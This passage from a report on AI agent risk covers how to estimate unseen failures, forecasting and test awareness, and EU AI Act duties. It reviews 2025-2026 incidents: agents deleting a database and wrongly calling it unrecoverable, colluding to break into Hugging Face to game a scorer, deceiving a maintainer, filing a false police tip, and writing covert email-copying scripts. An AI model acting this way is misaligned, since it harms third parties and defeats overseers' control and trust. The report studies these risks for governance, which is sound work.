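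The rule also assumes that the orders differ from one another. Ordering the same box of paper 300 times is closer to one test than to 300.

### Estimating what nobody has seen yet

When a test does produce failures, the pattern of repeats contains information about the failures still to come. Suppose the provider runs 3,000 test orders and the reviewers find 60 failures, which they sort into 25 kinds:

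| How often each kind appeared | Number of kinds | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 15 | 15 |
| Twice | 5 | 10 |
| More than twice | 5 | 35 |
| Total | 25 | 60 |

I. J. Good and Alan Turing, who worked together as codebreakers in the Second World War, found a simple way to estimate the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind. It is the number of kinds that have appeared once, divided by the total number of failures:

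15 / 60 = 25%

The reason is that each failure can be used to test how well the other 59 predict it. If one of the 60 failures is removed at random, the rest will include one like it unless it was the only one of its kind, which is true of 15 out of 60.

Ecologists face a similar problem when they want to know how many species they have missed in a forest. Anne Chao, a statistician, devised an estimate now called Chao1, which uses the number of kinds that appeared once (f₁) and twice (f₂):

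unseen kinds ≥ f₁² / (2f₂) = 15² / (2 × 5) = 22.5

By this estimate, at least 22 or 23 kinds of failure remain undiscovered, so the 3,000 test orders have revealed at best slightly more than half of all kinds. If 15 kinds, rather than five, had appeared twice, the estimate would fall to 7.5, because frequent repeats suggest that few new kinds are left to find. Chao1 gives only a minimum, because no sample can distinguish a few dozen rare kinds from thousands that are each extremely rare.

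Nearly half of all kinds of failure may be missing from the provider's list, but these would account for only a quarter of the next failures because they are mostly the rarer kinds. Neither estimate shows how serious the missing kinds are.

Both estimates also depend on how someone sorts the failures. If an employee files all 15 one-off failures under "other mistakes", no kind has appeared only once, and both estimates drop to zero. A company could use broader categories to lower the estimates without reducing any risk, so it should set the categories before the test starts.

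Trials like *Agents of Chaos* can't supply the figures for these formulas. Shapira and colleagues chose their cases to illustrate different weaknesses, so applying the first formula to all eleven cases would give a 100% chance that the next failure is new, whatever the agents were like. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of automated red teaming in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. Because red teaming concentrates on prompts that cause failures, it can show where and how a model fails but not how likely it is to fail.

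### From a thousand requests to a billion

A provider may test a model on thousands of requests before customers send it billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to predict from the small test what would happen in deployment.

Because a language model's answers vary, a request that it refused once may still have a small chance of producing a harmful answer. Jones and colleagues measured that chance for each test request, even when no harmful answer had appeared. They then looked at the riskiest requests. As the number of requests n grows, the highest probability to expect among them, Q(n), tends to follow a power law:

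−log Q(n) = c · n^(−β)

The constants c and β come from the ten riskiest requests in the test. Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a 10⁻⁴ chance of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 10⁻³ chance. The size of the exponent has fallen by a quarter, from 4 to 3, and under the power law it falls by another quarter with every tenfold increase:

| Number of requests | Highest chance of a harmful answer | Basis |
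|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁴ = 0.01% | Test |
| 1,000 | 10⁻³ = 0.1% | Test |
| 10,000 | 10^(−2.25) ≈ 0.6% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 10^(−1.69) ≈ 2% | Forecast |

A provider that saw no harmful answers in testing would learn that 100,000 requests probably include one that would produce a harmful answer about once in every 50 attempts.

Jones and colleagues checked the method with requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true figure 86% of the time. That is impressive for such a small sample, but it means that when the forecast is 2%, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 0.2% to 20%. About a third of all their forecasts of the riskiest request were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high. They also never tested a deployment more than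 a thousand times larger than the evaluation, and going from thousands of requests to billions is a millionfold increase.

The method also needs someone to name the behaviour first, so it can quantify risks already on a list but can't identify new ones.

### When the rare requests are a different kind

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) report a more worrying result in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. They applied the forecast to real user prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model's answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested.

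This is partly because a small sample of requests may contain none of the most dangerous kind. Schwarzer and Niekum describe a prompt that appears once in a hundred million requests. A test of a million requests will probably not include it, while a deployment with ten billion will include it about a hundred times. If a model's responses to common requests reveal little about its responses to rare ones, no forecast based on the common ones can work. The way the buying agent handles a thousand emails about toner may reveal nothing about how it would handle the one that mentions an employee's operation.

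Their solution is to change the model rather than the forecast, by training it so that its worst results on a large set of tasks match the forecast from a small set. In two artificial settings, a game about keeping a password secret and a simulated maze with traps, this cut the forecast's squared error by factors of 14 to 60. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training typically improved the forecast about threefold for one small model.

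Other researchers deliberately make rare failures more common, then correct for the increase. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes making an unsafe version of a model, collecting its harmful answers and reweighting them to reflect how often the original would give them. If the unsafe version gives an answer a thousand times as often as the original, each occurrence counts as one thousandth.

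Eshra and colleagues estimate the probability of rare failures in stages. Suppose they generate 100 prompts, keep the 10 that produce the worst behaviour, generate 100 more that are at least as bad, and keep the worst 10 again. If 30 of the next 100 produce failures, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.3%. They tested two of the leading models of 2026 and ten open ones. They needed as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how likely a model was to give excessively long answers.

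But that probability applies to prompts that Eshra and colleagues built from random numbers, and it changed substantially when they built the prompts differently. They therefore recommend using the results to compare models under the same conditions and warn against reading them as rates in real use. Producing failures on purpose is also risky. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that severe failures may be dangerous even during an evaluation, and some test runs of agents in 2026 turned into real incidents.

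### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has tried to make testing closely resemble real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed identifying details, and had a new model write the next reply. They measured how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour appeared in the replies and compared these rates with the rates after release. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

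When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84% of the time. For the kinds of misbehaviour where the simulation could be compared with tests made from deliberately difficult prompts, it was right 92% of the time and the tests were right 54% of the time. But for GPT-5.4, simply forecasting that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's did no worse overall.

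The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking. In reward hacking, a model learns to do whatever earned a reward in training instead of what the user wants. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the largest errors arose because the simulation did not accurately reproduce the model's working environment. With a perfect copy, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

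This makes agents hard to test, because an agent depends on its environment at every step. To replay last month's toner order, the provider would have to recreate the suppliers' prices and stock at the time, and work out how each supplier would have answered emails that the old agent never sent. Williams and colleagues report promising results from simulating tools, but their main figures come from chat conversations and exclude OpenAI's business customers and its coding agent.

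The study is also one of the few to look for misbehaviour that nobody has listed. An automated audit searches the simulated replies for new kinds of misbehaviour before anyone counts how often each kind occurs. Williams and colleagues show that this would have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared. They did this analysis in hindsight, which is easier than spotting a new problem at the time. They estimate that they could expect to detect a new kind only if it occurred at a rate of at least about 0.003%, or three in 100,000. A rarer kind could still affect many people if the model answers billions of requests.

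### When real use stops resembling the test

All these estimates depend on the assumption that future use will resemble the sample. Jones and colleagues state this and leave changes in use for later research. The assumption is reasonable for a chatbot that answers similar questions from one month to the next, but it can suddenly become false for an agent.

Suppose the buying agent completes its 300 clean orders without access to the office mailbox, and the company then grants that access. The 1% limit still applies to the old arrangement, but it doesn't cover the risk of the agent disclosing an email from the mailbox, which it couldn't have done during the test. Replacing the agent's language model causes a similar problem for every earlier result. The provider can repeat the test after each change, but if it needs 300,000 orders to reach a useful limit and changes the model every few months,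 it may never finish testing one version before the next replaces it.

Risk is harder to estimate from tests when attackers adapt. If 299 attackers fail to fool the agent and the next one succeeds, the failure rate so far is one in 300, but later attackers can copy the method that worked. In *Agents of Chaos*, attempts to impersonate an owner failed before one succeeded, so an estimate based on the earlier attempts would have made the risk look low.

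Finally, Williams and colleagues note that models sometimes detect that they are being tested and behave differently. Suppose the buying agent would mishandle 1% of real orders but handles every order correctly when it recognises a test. If it recognises nine tests out of ten, 3,000 test orders will produce about three failures instead of 30. If it recognises all of them, the provider could run a million tests without a failure and learn nothing about how often the agent mishandles real orders.

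This problem is worst in artificial tests. When Williams and colleagues used real conversations, models showed signs of recognising a test far less often than in traditional evaluations, and about as often as in ordinary use. So a provider can reduce the problem by basing tests on real use. But ordinary conversations rarely contain the extreme situations that lead to the worst harm. Williams and colleagues still consider purpose-built tests crucial for those situations, but models are more likely to recognise such tests.

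### What a regulator can believe

If an agent discloses medical details in even one test, a regulator can believe that it is capable of doing so with the permissions it had in that test. The provider can't refute this with a thousand runs in which the agent disclosed nothing.

Testing that finds no failures only puts an upper limit on how often one version of the agent fails, with one set of permissions and one kind of use, in ways that the reviewers would have recognised. A regulator therefore needs to know how many runs there were, how the provider chose them and what the reviewers looked for, not just that the provider tested the agent extensively. The limit no longer applies when the model, the permissions or the users change. This supports the argument by Gardhouse and colleagues that intermittent oversight doesn't equip regulators to supervise agents.

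Fixing every failure found in a test doesn't mean that none remain. Suppose the provider that found 60 failures in 3,000 orders corrects all 25 kinds, and that the corrections work perfectly and cause no new problems. Fifteen of the 3,000 orders failed in a way that appeared only once, so by Good and Turing's method, about 15 in 3,000 future orders, or 0.5%, should fail in ways that nobody has seen. At a million orders a year, that is about 5,000 failures of kinds that aren't in the provider's risk register.

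From the sample, the regulator would know roughly how many unlisted problems to expect, but not whether they will be as minor as surplus boxes of coffee or as serious as emails about someone's operation. The agent's permissions at least show which of the two is possible.

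## Which risks in the agent incidents of 2025 and 2026 had been listed beforehand?

Between July 2025 and November 2026, AI agents deleted a customer's live data, broke into another company's servers and sent a false tip to the police. Companies, researchers and regulators had already written lists of risks, which can be checked against these incidents. If a list included both the harm and the route to it, the problem was that nobody acted on the entry; otherwise, the list was incomplete.

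### Reading only what came first

Only documents published before an incident count as warnings about it. OWASP's list for agents, for example, covers the misuse of tools, but it appeared in December 2025, so it can't count as a warning about an incident in July 2025. The documents include public catalogues, companies' safety frameworks, the EU's Code of Practice and system cards, which are developers' reports on how a model behaved in safety tests. The two questions for each incident are whether anyone had listed the class of harm and whether anyone had listed the path that led to it.

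In hindsight, it is too easy to say that an incident's class of risk had been listed. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, lists "loss of control", which is so broad that almost any incident with an agent fits it.

Sometimes a fairly specific warning resembles a later incident without having predicted it. O'Reilly's *Whistle blowing models* describes Anthropic's finding that its Claude models tried to contact the police when someone asked them to do something that might be illegal. CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test* reports that Project Vend's shop agent also tried to contact the FBI. In July 2026 a Claude model did send a message to the police, but it was practising on web pages and had no crime to report. Tests for the earlier behaviour would have checked how Claude responds to suspicious requests, and this task contained none.

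A fair standard counts a risk as listed if an earlier entry was specific enough to suggest a test or safeguard that would have caught the incident. Requiring an entry to match the incident's details would be too strict, because no risk would then count as listed. Nobody had predicted, for example, a false tip about one particular murder at 11:27 on a Saturday night. Applying the standard takes judgement, and some risks could reasonably be classified the other way.

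### A live database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's coding agent, which writes and runs programs from a user's description. He had told the agent to change nothing more without his permission, but it deleted the application's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent then told him that the data could not be restored, but he was able to recover it.

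Lemkin discovered the deletion himself and made it public. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called it unacceptable, and the company began separating customers' development databases from their live ones. Zhao and colleagues cite the case as an example of a provider taking this precaution only after an agent had deleted live data.

Both the class of risk and the path to it were on public lists by then. Ruan and colleagues included data loss and corruption among the risks in *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox* (2024), which tested agents with simulated tools. In late 2024, a year before its list for agents, OWASP published a list for applications built on language models. Its entry on "excessive agency" gave the example of a tool that only needs to read a database but logs in with an account that can also delete from it. The match isn't exact, because Replit's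 agent did need to write data. But the same safeguard applies, which is to withhold access to live data that the task doesn't require, and software engineers were already separating development from live databases long before there were agents.

Lemkin had ordered the agent to stop making changes, but it still had permission to delete data. Outsiders can't tell whether Replit had judged such a deletion unlikely, had left customers to guard against it or had never discussed it. Because the danger was widely known, this looks most like a dismissed risk.

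### Agents that were supposed to work alone

A year later, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit a weakness in a program and retrieve hidden data as proof. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had produced a correct answer to 198 of the tasks. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible to solve.

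Agents that were stuck found a way to leave messages for one another. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one person from Redwood Research investigated this at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

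The hundreds of agents that broke into Hugging Face already had a way to work out the hidden data without solving the tasks. But they believed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the data, which OpenAI's version did not do. METR concludes that they seem to have attacked the company mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords, in OpenAI's internal systems. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and its staff connected the alert to the intrusion the next day.

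Many of the risks in these incidents were already on record. People have known about reward hacking for at least a decade. In the system card for its o1 model, published in September 2024, OpenAI described a security test whose target was offline by mistake. The model found a weakness in the system running the test and used it to get the answer. So it had been public for almost two years that a single agent given a faulty test could break its limits. In December 2025, researchers working with Alibaba's ROME model noticed agents attempting unauthorised activities such as mining cryptocurrency, according to Hindustan Times.

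The agents' cooperation was harder to foresee. Hammond and colleagues had listed collusion in early 2025, but they meant cooperation between agents that are meant to compete. OpenAI's agents had separate tasks and no reason to compete. Some ran experiments that might make them fail their own task, because the results would help the others. OpenAI believes that training agents to work in teams led some of them to look for partners when they had been given none. One of the independent investigators titled a post about the attack *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

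The agents' activity should have surprised OpenAI less in July than in April. An agent left the first message for other agents on 12 May. Later that month, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to the agents' message board, but they decided the test did not need to stop. When the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the leaders handling it did not know that the board existed or why it mattered. The knowledge was split among teams in one company, much as it can be split among companies in a supply chain.

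In the spring, OpenAI had not listed the teamwork as a possible path. By the end of June, some employees had seen it but dismissed the risk, judging that the test could go on.

### A test with the safeguards switched off

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a similar incident in the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a security challenge that the institute ran 122 times on simulated networks with seven models. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous requests, in order to find the limits of what the models could do.

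In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet. The most serious was an attempt to insert malicious code into a public software project. The agent invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. AISI has found no resulting harm. Its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour.

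Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35. The remaining five models took none in 44 runs. The runs were not independent, so these figures don't show that Mythos 5 fails 21% of the time. One agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, and most of the 19 actions came from a single sustained effort. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* also warns against reading the figures as a failure rate for commercial products, since customers don't get the models in this form.

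Researchers had seen models deceive people before. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 described a test in which the model told a worker that it had a vision impairment when it needed him or her to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 seemed more willing than earlier models to manipulate or deceive others in some tests when told to pursue a narrow goal single-mindedly. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that Anthropic considered the overall risk from the model taking such actions on its own low but not negligible.

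Nobody told AISI's agents to deceive anyone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge look impossible to solve within the rules, which may have made the agent more likely to break them. But AISI points out that this can't fully explain the misbehaviour, because agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed.

AISI has said that it considered the general risk of giving agents internet access and judged it acceptable for earlier models, but did not review that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It had opened the connection so that agents could download tools, and it did not anticipate or list the risk that they would use the connection against real people.

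OpenAI had also announced on 21 July that its agents were behind the attack on Hugging Face. The first unsanctioned action in AISI's test took place four days later, on 25 July. That warning left very little time to redesign the test, but enough to pause it.

### Two web forms

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic disclosed several cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions on websites. In one case, a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had been instructed to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On 18 July the model came to a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip claiming to remember someone matching the description near the scene.

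The website marked the tip as spam, so no investigator received it. Anthropic did not notice for 72 days. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the company found the tip on 28 September, ended the automated test and told the police on 7 October. Anthropic considers the real-world impact of the cases in its report minimal. The police called the delay unacceptable and pointed out that unsolved murders involve grieving families.

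Anthropic had listed a few risks in Claude's instructions before the model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes Anthropic's explanation that it had told Claude never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive. It had not ruled out submitting forms. Each of the five prohibitions blocks a familiar way for a browsing agent to do damage, but a police tip needs no account, costs nothing and destroys nothing, so submitting one could comply with all five.

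Of the five incidents, this is the clearest case of a path that had not been listed beforehand. A rule about the effect, such as "send nothing to anyone outside the company", would have covered it even if nobody had thought of the police. Anthropic could also have enforced such a rule by blocking submissions.

In another case, Anthropic asked an unreleased model to fill in a practice version of a government form. Mint reports that when the practice version failed to open or closed by accident, the model submitted the real form on the real website. Anthropic calls most of the behaviour in its report "persistence", meaning Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026).

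Miehling and colleagues had already described similar behavior in early 2025. Like the agent that renamed a user in their simulated workplace, this one found that something it needed was missing and used a substitute that no one had approved. A test based on the workplace example would have removed the practice form to see what the model did next.

Anthropic had also found persistence in its own models when it investigated earlier incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations during security tests. It found that the models were willing to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. Its previous system cards had described milder forms of this behaviour, but it considered the new cases more serious. Anthropic had therefore listed the risk but underestimated its severity. For risks like this, a company needs to revise its estimates with each new model, even if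 it adds no new risks to its list.

### A fitness document that turned into email scripts

On 18 November 2026 OpenAI disclosed an incident from a training run a month earlier. *Agent baut nach Compaction heimliche Mail-Kopie* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that an agent running on an internal research model had to write a document about health and fitness priorities. When the record of its work grew too long, the software replaced it with a summary, which is routine for agents on long tasks. The summary was accurate and still described the fitness document.

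The agent nevertheless looked for a script about vehicle expenses, which nobody had mentioned. When it could not find one, it assumed that a colleague had set up the environment again. It wrote scripts that would have secretly copied outgoing expense emails to an unauthorised address. It never ran them, and no email left the system. OpenAI's automatic monitoring detected the scripts.

Leaks of private information appear in nearly every risk catalogue. The risk from an agent's memory was also known. OWASP's list for agents has an entry for corrupted memory, and in September OpenAI had disclosed that a research model added instructions to its own notes to try to escape its usual restrictions. The obvious precaution after that case is to check what an agent writes to itself, but in this incident the check would have found only an accurate summary about fitness.

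OpenAI thinks the behaviour might have come from training meant to help its models resist prompt injection, but it is not certain. If so, a safeguard led to the problem, as one did when the Cruise taxi pulled over to the side of the road.

Unlike the agents in the other incidents, which were trying to do what someone had asked by means that nobody wanted, this agent dropped its task and took up one that nobody had set. Reed and colleagues' distinction between the goal, which the user controls, and the means, which the agent chooses, assumes that this doesn't happen. An analyst who asked how writing a fitness document could go wrong would never have thought of expense emails, but one who started from the agent's permissions might have asked what would happen if a script it wrote emailed the wrong person.

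### Unlisted paths and ignored warnings

The verdicts on the five incidents look like this, with Anthropic's two forms shown separately:

| Incident | Had anyone listed the class? | Had anyone listed the path? | How the risk was missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit's agent deletes a live database | Yes, data loss | Yes, too much access to a database | Dismissed risk |
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | Yes, cheating and unauthorised access | One agent breaking out of a faulty test, but not hundreds working together | Unlisted path, then dismissed risk |
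| AISI's agents target real people | Yes, deception | Deceiving a person to finish a task, but AISI did not expect it in this test | Dismissed risk and unlisted path |
| Claude sends the police a false tip | Only broadly, as false information | No | Unlisted path |
| Claude submits a real government form | Yes, working around a restriction | In research, but apparently not for this test | Unlisted path |
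| OpenAI's agent writes scripts to copy emails | Yes, leaks of private information | No | Unlisted path |

Unlisted paths to harm were the most common gap, and played a part in every incident except Replit's. The harms all belonged to listed classes, but this is weaker evidence of foresight than it seems, because entries as broad as "deception" and "data loss" cover most harms.

The count also gives the false police tip as much weight as the attack on Hugging Face. Only Replit's and OpenAI's agents did much more than cause a nuisance, and in both cases the warnings had been specific. OWASP had described an agent with too much access to a database, and OpenAI's employees had seen the message board. A longer list of risks would not have helped either company much. Replit needed to separate two databases, and at OpenAI, someone with the authority to stop the test needed to know what other employees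 had seen.

No amount of attention to existing lists would have been enough to anticipate the police tip or the email scripts. Both were harmless, partly by luck. If the website's spam filter had let the tip through, detectives could have spent time on a witness who did not exist.

### Thirty incidents and twenty-three lists

Five incidents are a small sample, and *AGENT-RISK*, published in October 2026, uses a larger one. Zhao and colleagues reviewed 85 papers and reports to decide which characteristics of an agent matter most when a company assesses a change to it. As part of this work, they used two language models from different families to code 23 taxonomies, surveys and governance frameworks, along with 30 incidents from a public database. The incidents were from 2025 and 2026 and involved agents with tools. Each model independently coded every document against 20 candidate characteristics.

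Zhao and colleagues selected six of the 20:

- points at which someone or something must approve an action
- incomplete records
- long tasks
- new releases of the underlying model
- memory, budgets or tools that several agents share
- signs that let a model tell a test from real use

Several of these risks fit the five incidents. OpenAI's agents communicated through a shared service, and AISI's later agents picked up accounts that an earlier one had left. AISI also relied on a judgement it had made about older models.

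The last risk on the list occurred in reverse. Researchers usually worry that a model will recognise a test and behave unusually well, but in Anthropic's security tests, Claude tended to dismiss or misread evidence that it was on the real internet. A model that mistakes the real world for a test may act more recklessly. AISI still can't say when its agent understood that its actions were real.

The survey can't show whether the incidents had been listed beforehand, because it doesn't order the documents by date. Some of the 23 sources date from 2026 and could have drawn on the incidents of 2025. A characteristic could qualify by appearing often in either the sources or the incidents, so one that was common in the sources did not need to match any incident. Zhao and colleagues also selected only characteristics that their own method can analyse, which they acknowledge is partly circular.

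The names of all 23 sources, the versions used and the identifiers of the 30 incidents are public, so each incident could be compared with only the sources published before it. People should do at least part of this comparison, because a language model trained on reports of an incident may conclude with hindsight that an older source listed the risk when it did not.

### Incidents that nobody reports

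All five incidents are public because somebody chose to disclose them. OpenAI published its first reports under a new disclosure framework only in September 2026 (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). Two months later, California's attorney general sued the company and alleged that the attack on Hugging Face was one of at least 80 incidents, according to ITPro. The state claims that most of them had not been public, while OpenAI denies that it systematically neglects safety (Inc. Russia, 2026). No court has ruled on the allegations. If the number is roughly right, outsiders can study only a small share of OpenAI's incidents, and nobody knows whether those are typical.

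Only Replit's incident involved a customer using a product. The other four came from tests or training, where safeguards were sometimes deliberately reduced and tasks were sometimes impossible. These four are good evidence of what agents can do, but not of what usually goes wrong in an office. A list of risks based on them would give a lot of space to break-ins and very little to routine mistakes, such as ordering the wrong amount of toner.

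The uneventful runs are mostly missing too. One exception is Anthropic's review of its security tests, which found three break-ins in more than 141,000 runs, according to *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026). That is about one in 47,000, while AISI had unsanctioned actions in one run out of 12. The rates aren't comparable, because Anthropic counted intrusions into real organisations, mostly in tests that were not supposed to reach the internet, whereas AISI counted any action outside the limits of a test that was connected to the internet. A company can't use either figure to estimate how often its own agent will cause harm.

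News coverage probably exaggerates how often incidents come as a surprise, because an agent that tips off the police is more newsworthy than one that overpays for printer paper in a way everyone expected. But people most easily find the problems they already watch for. OpenAI's monitoring picked up the email scripts because a monitoring system can recognise the secret copying of email as wrong. A slow harm, such as the loss of skills that La Malfa and colleagues describe, would not set off an alarm. So although the five incidents revealed no unlisted class of risk, that is only weak evidence that the lists are complete.

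## What does the law require a provider to foresee?

The EU AI Act requires providers to identify risks only for some systems and some kinds of harm, and only where the provider could reasonably have foreseen the risk and can do something about it. An agent can therefore cause serious harm in a way that its provider's risk register does not include, even though the provider listed every risk the Act required.

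The Act has no separate category for agents. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the existing definitions cover them, though the Commission describes its thinking on agents as "only preliminary". The duty to identify risks applies to providers of high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or the safety component of a product, that needs an outside safety assessment under EU law, as many medical devices do. It is also high-risk if it is meant for a sensitive use listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, education or credit scoring.

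The agent that buys office supplies does none of these things. Its provider must follow the Act's transparency rules and its bans, such as the one on harmful manipulation, but doesn't need a risk register. Nannini and colleagues conclude that no EU law requires the provider of such an agent to ensure before release that it won't harm people in normal use. The Cyber Resilience Act covers software, but only its protection against attack and disruption. The General Product Safety Regulation covers harm to consumers, but probably doesn't apply to software sold by itself.

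### What goes on the list

For a high-risk system, the list starts from the *intended purpose*. This is the use that the provider intends, including its context and conditions, as the provider describes it in the instructions, advertising and technical documents. Risk here again means probability combined with severity, as Article 3(2) defines it. Under Article 9(2), the provider has to:

1. identify and analyse the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system for its intended purpose
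2. estimate and evaluate the risks of that use and of reasonably foreseeable misuse
3. evaluate any other risks that appear in the data it must collect after release
4. take measures against the risks it has identified

The provider must keep repeating these steps for as long as the system is in use.

Article 3(13) defines *reasonably foreseeable misuse* as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. If the instructions tell recruiters to read each CV before rejecting anyone, a recruiter who approves rejections without reading the CVs is misusing the system in a way any provider should expect. But an agent may behave strangely even when everyone follows the instructions. That is a risk of ordinary use, so the provider must list it only if it is known or reasonably foreseeable.

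The Act doesn't define "reasonably foreseeable", and which risks qualify depends heavily on whose foresight counts. Someone who has read about the agent that renamed a user in a simulated workplace will foresee more risks than someone who hasn't.

Article 9(3) further limits the duty to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce or eliminate through the system's design or development, or by giving adequate technical information. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Article therefore doesn't adequately address harms from emergent behaviour that the provider did not anticipate. But a provider can prevent some harms without foreseeing them. For example, building an agent without the ability to send email prevents all harmful emails from it, including those nobody predicted. Many of an agent's risks could be prevented by design in this way, so it is the foreseeability test in Article 9(2),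 rather than Article 9(3), that excludes them from the duty.

Article 15 has no such test. It requires a high-risk system to be accurate, robust and consistent, and "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults in the system or its environment, particularly those that arise from its interaction with people or other systems. That wording does not limit the duty to faults that someone has listed, so Article 15 comes closer than any other part of the high-risk rules to covering unlisted paths.

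The Act's requirement for accuracy, robustness and consistency is also hard to apply. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the Act's examples of robustness are backups and fail-safe plans, which suit a component that breaks. But an agent can write to the wrong person without breaking down. Measuring accuracy requires a correct answer to compare with, and two good recruiters may rank the same five applicants differently. A provider that claims 94% accuracy has had to decide whose ranking is correct. Consistency usually means that accuracy and robustness vary little over time, so it is hard to assess for the same reasons.

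### When the duties apply

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Providers were supposed to have technical standards to follow when the rules took effect, but Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). They have since published one standard, on quality management. The standard on risk management, which would explain how to carry out Article 9, is still in development.

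Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) warns companies not to count on another postponement, because the new dates don't depend on the standards. It also describes a large exception for systems already on the market before the relevant date, which are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A recruitment agent released in November 2027 could therefore stay outside Article 9 for years. Much will depend on whether replacing the agent's language model counts as a significant design change, since providers often replace the model several times a year.

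### An agent that screens job applicants

Suppose a software firm sells an agent that reads CVs, ranks applicants, arranges interviews and drafts rejection emails. It can use the employer's applicant database, calendar and email, and it can search the web. Nannini and colleagues include a very similar agent in their survey of common uses. Because Annex III lists recruitment, the agent is high-risk however its provider describes the technology. Its Article 9 file might contain these entries:

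| Part of the file | Entry |
|---|---|
| Intended purpose | Rank applicants for office jobs, with a recruiter deciding on every rejection |
| Risk in ordinary use | The agent ranks women lower because most people hired in the past were men |
| Risk in ordinary use | The agent marks down applicants who took time off because of illness |
| Foreseeable misuse | A busy recruiter approves 200 rejections without reading the CVs |
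| Estimate | How often the ranking changes in 2,000 pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's first name |
| Measures | The agent can't send a rejection until a recruiter has opened the CV |
| Remaining risk | The test results, the limits that the provider set before testing, and its reasons for accepting what is left |

This file would be useful because it covers discrimination, the most familiar danger of automated recruitment, and a regulator could repeat its test and check its safeguard. But the provider could lawfully leave out at least three other harms, each for a different reason.

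**The agent wastes the employer's money.** When too few people apply, the agent pays to repost the advertisement every morning, and the employer receives a bill for €9,000. Article 9 covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A lawyer might argue that the bill falls under the right to property, but overspending on advertisements is very different from the harms that the Article is meant to prevent.

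**Many employers reject the same applicant.** Eight of the ten largest local employers use recruitment agents from different providers, all built on one company's language model. The model gives low marks to CVs with an unusual layout, so an applicant whom one employer might have overlooked can't get an interview at any of the eight. Each provider can test how its own agent handles layouts, but it can't see or change its competitors' rankings, so under Article 9(3) it could leave the combined effect out of its risk management.

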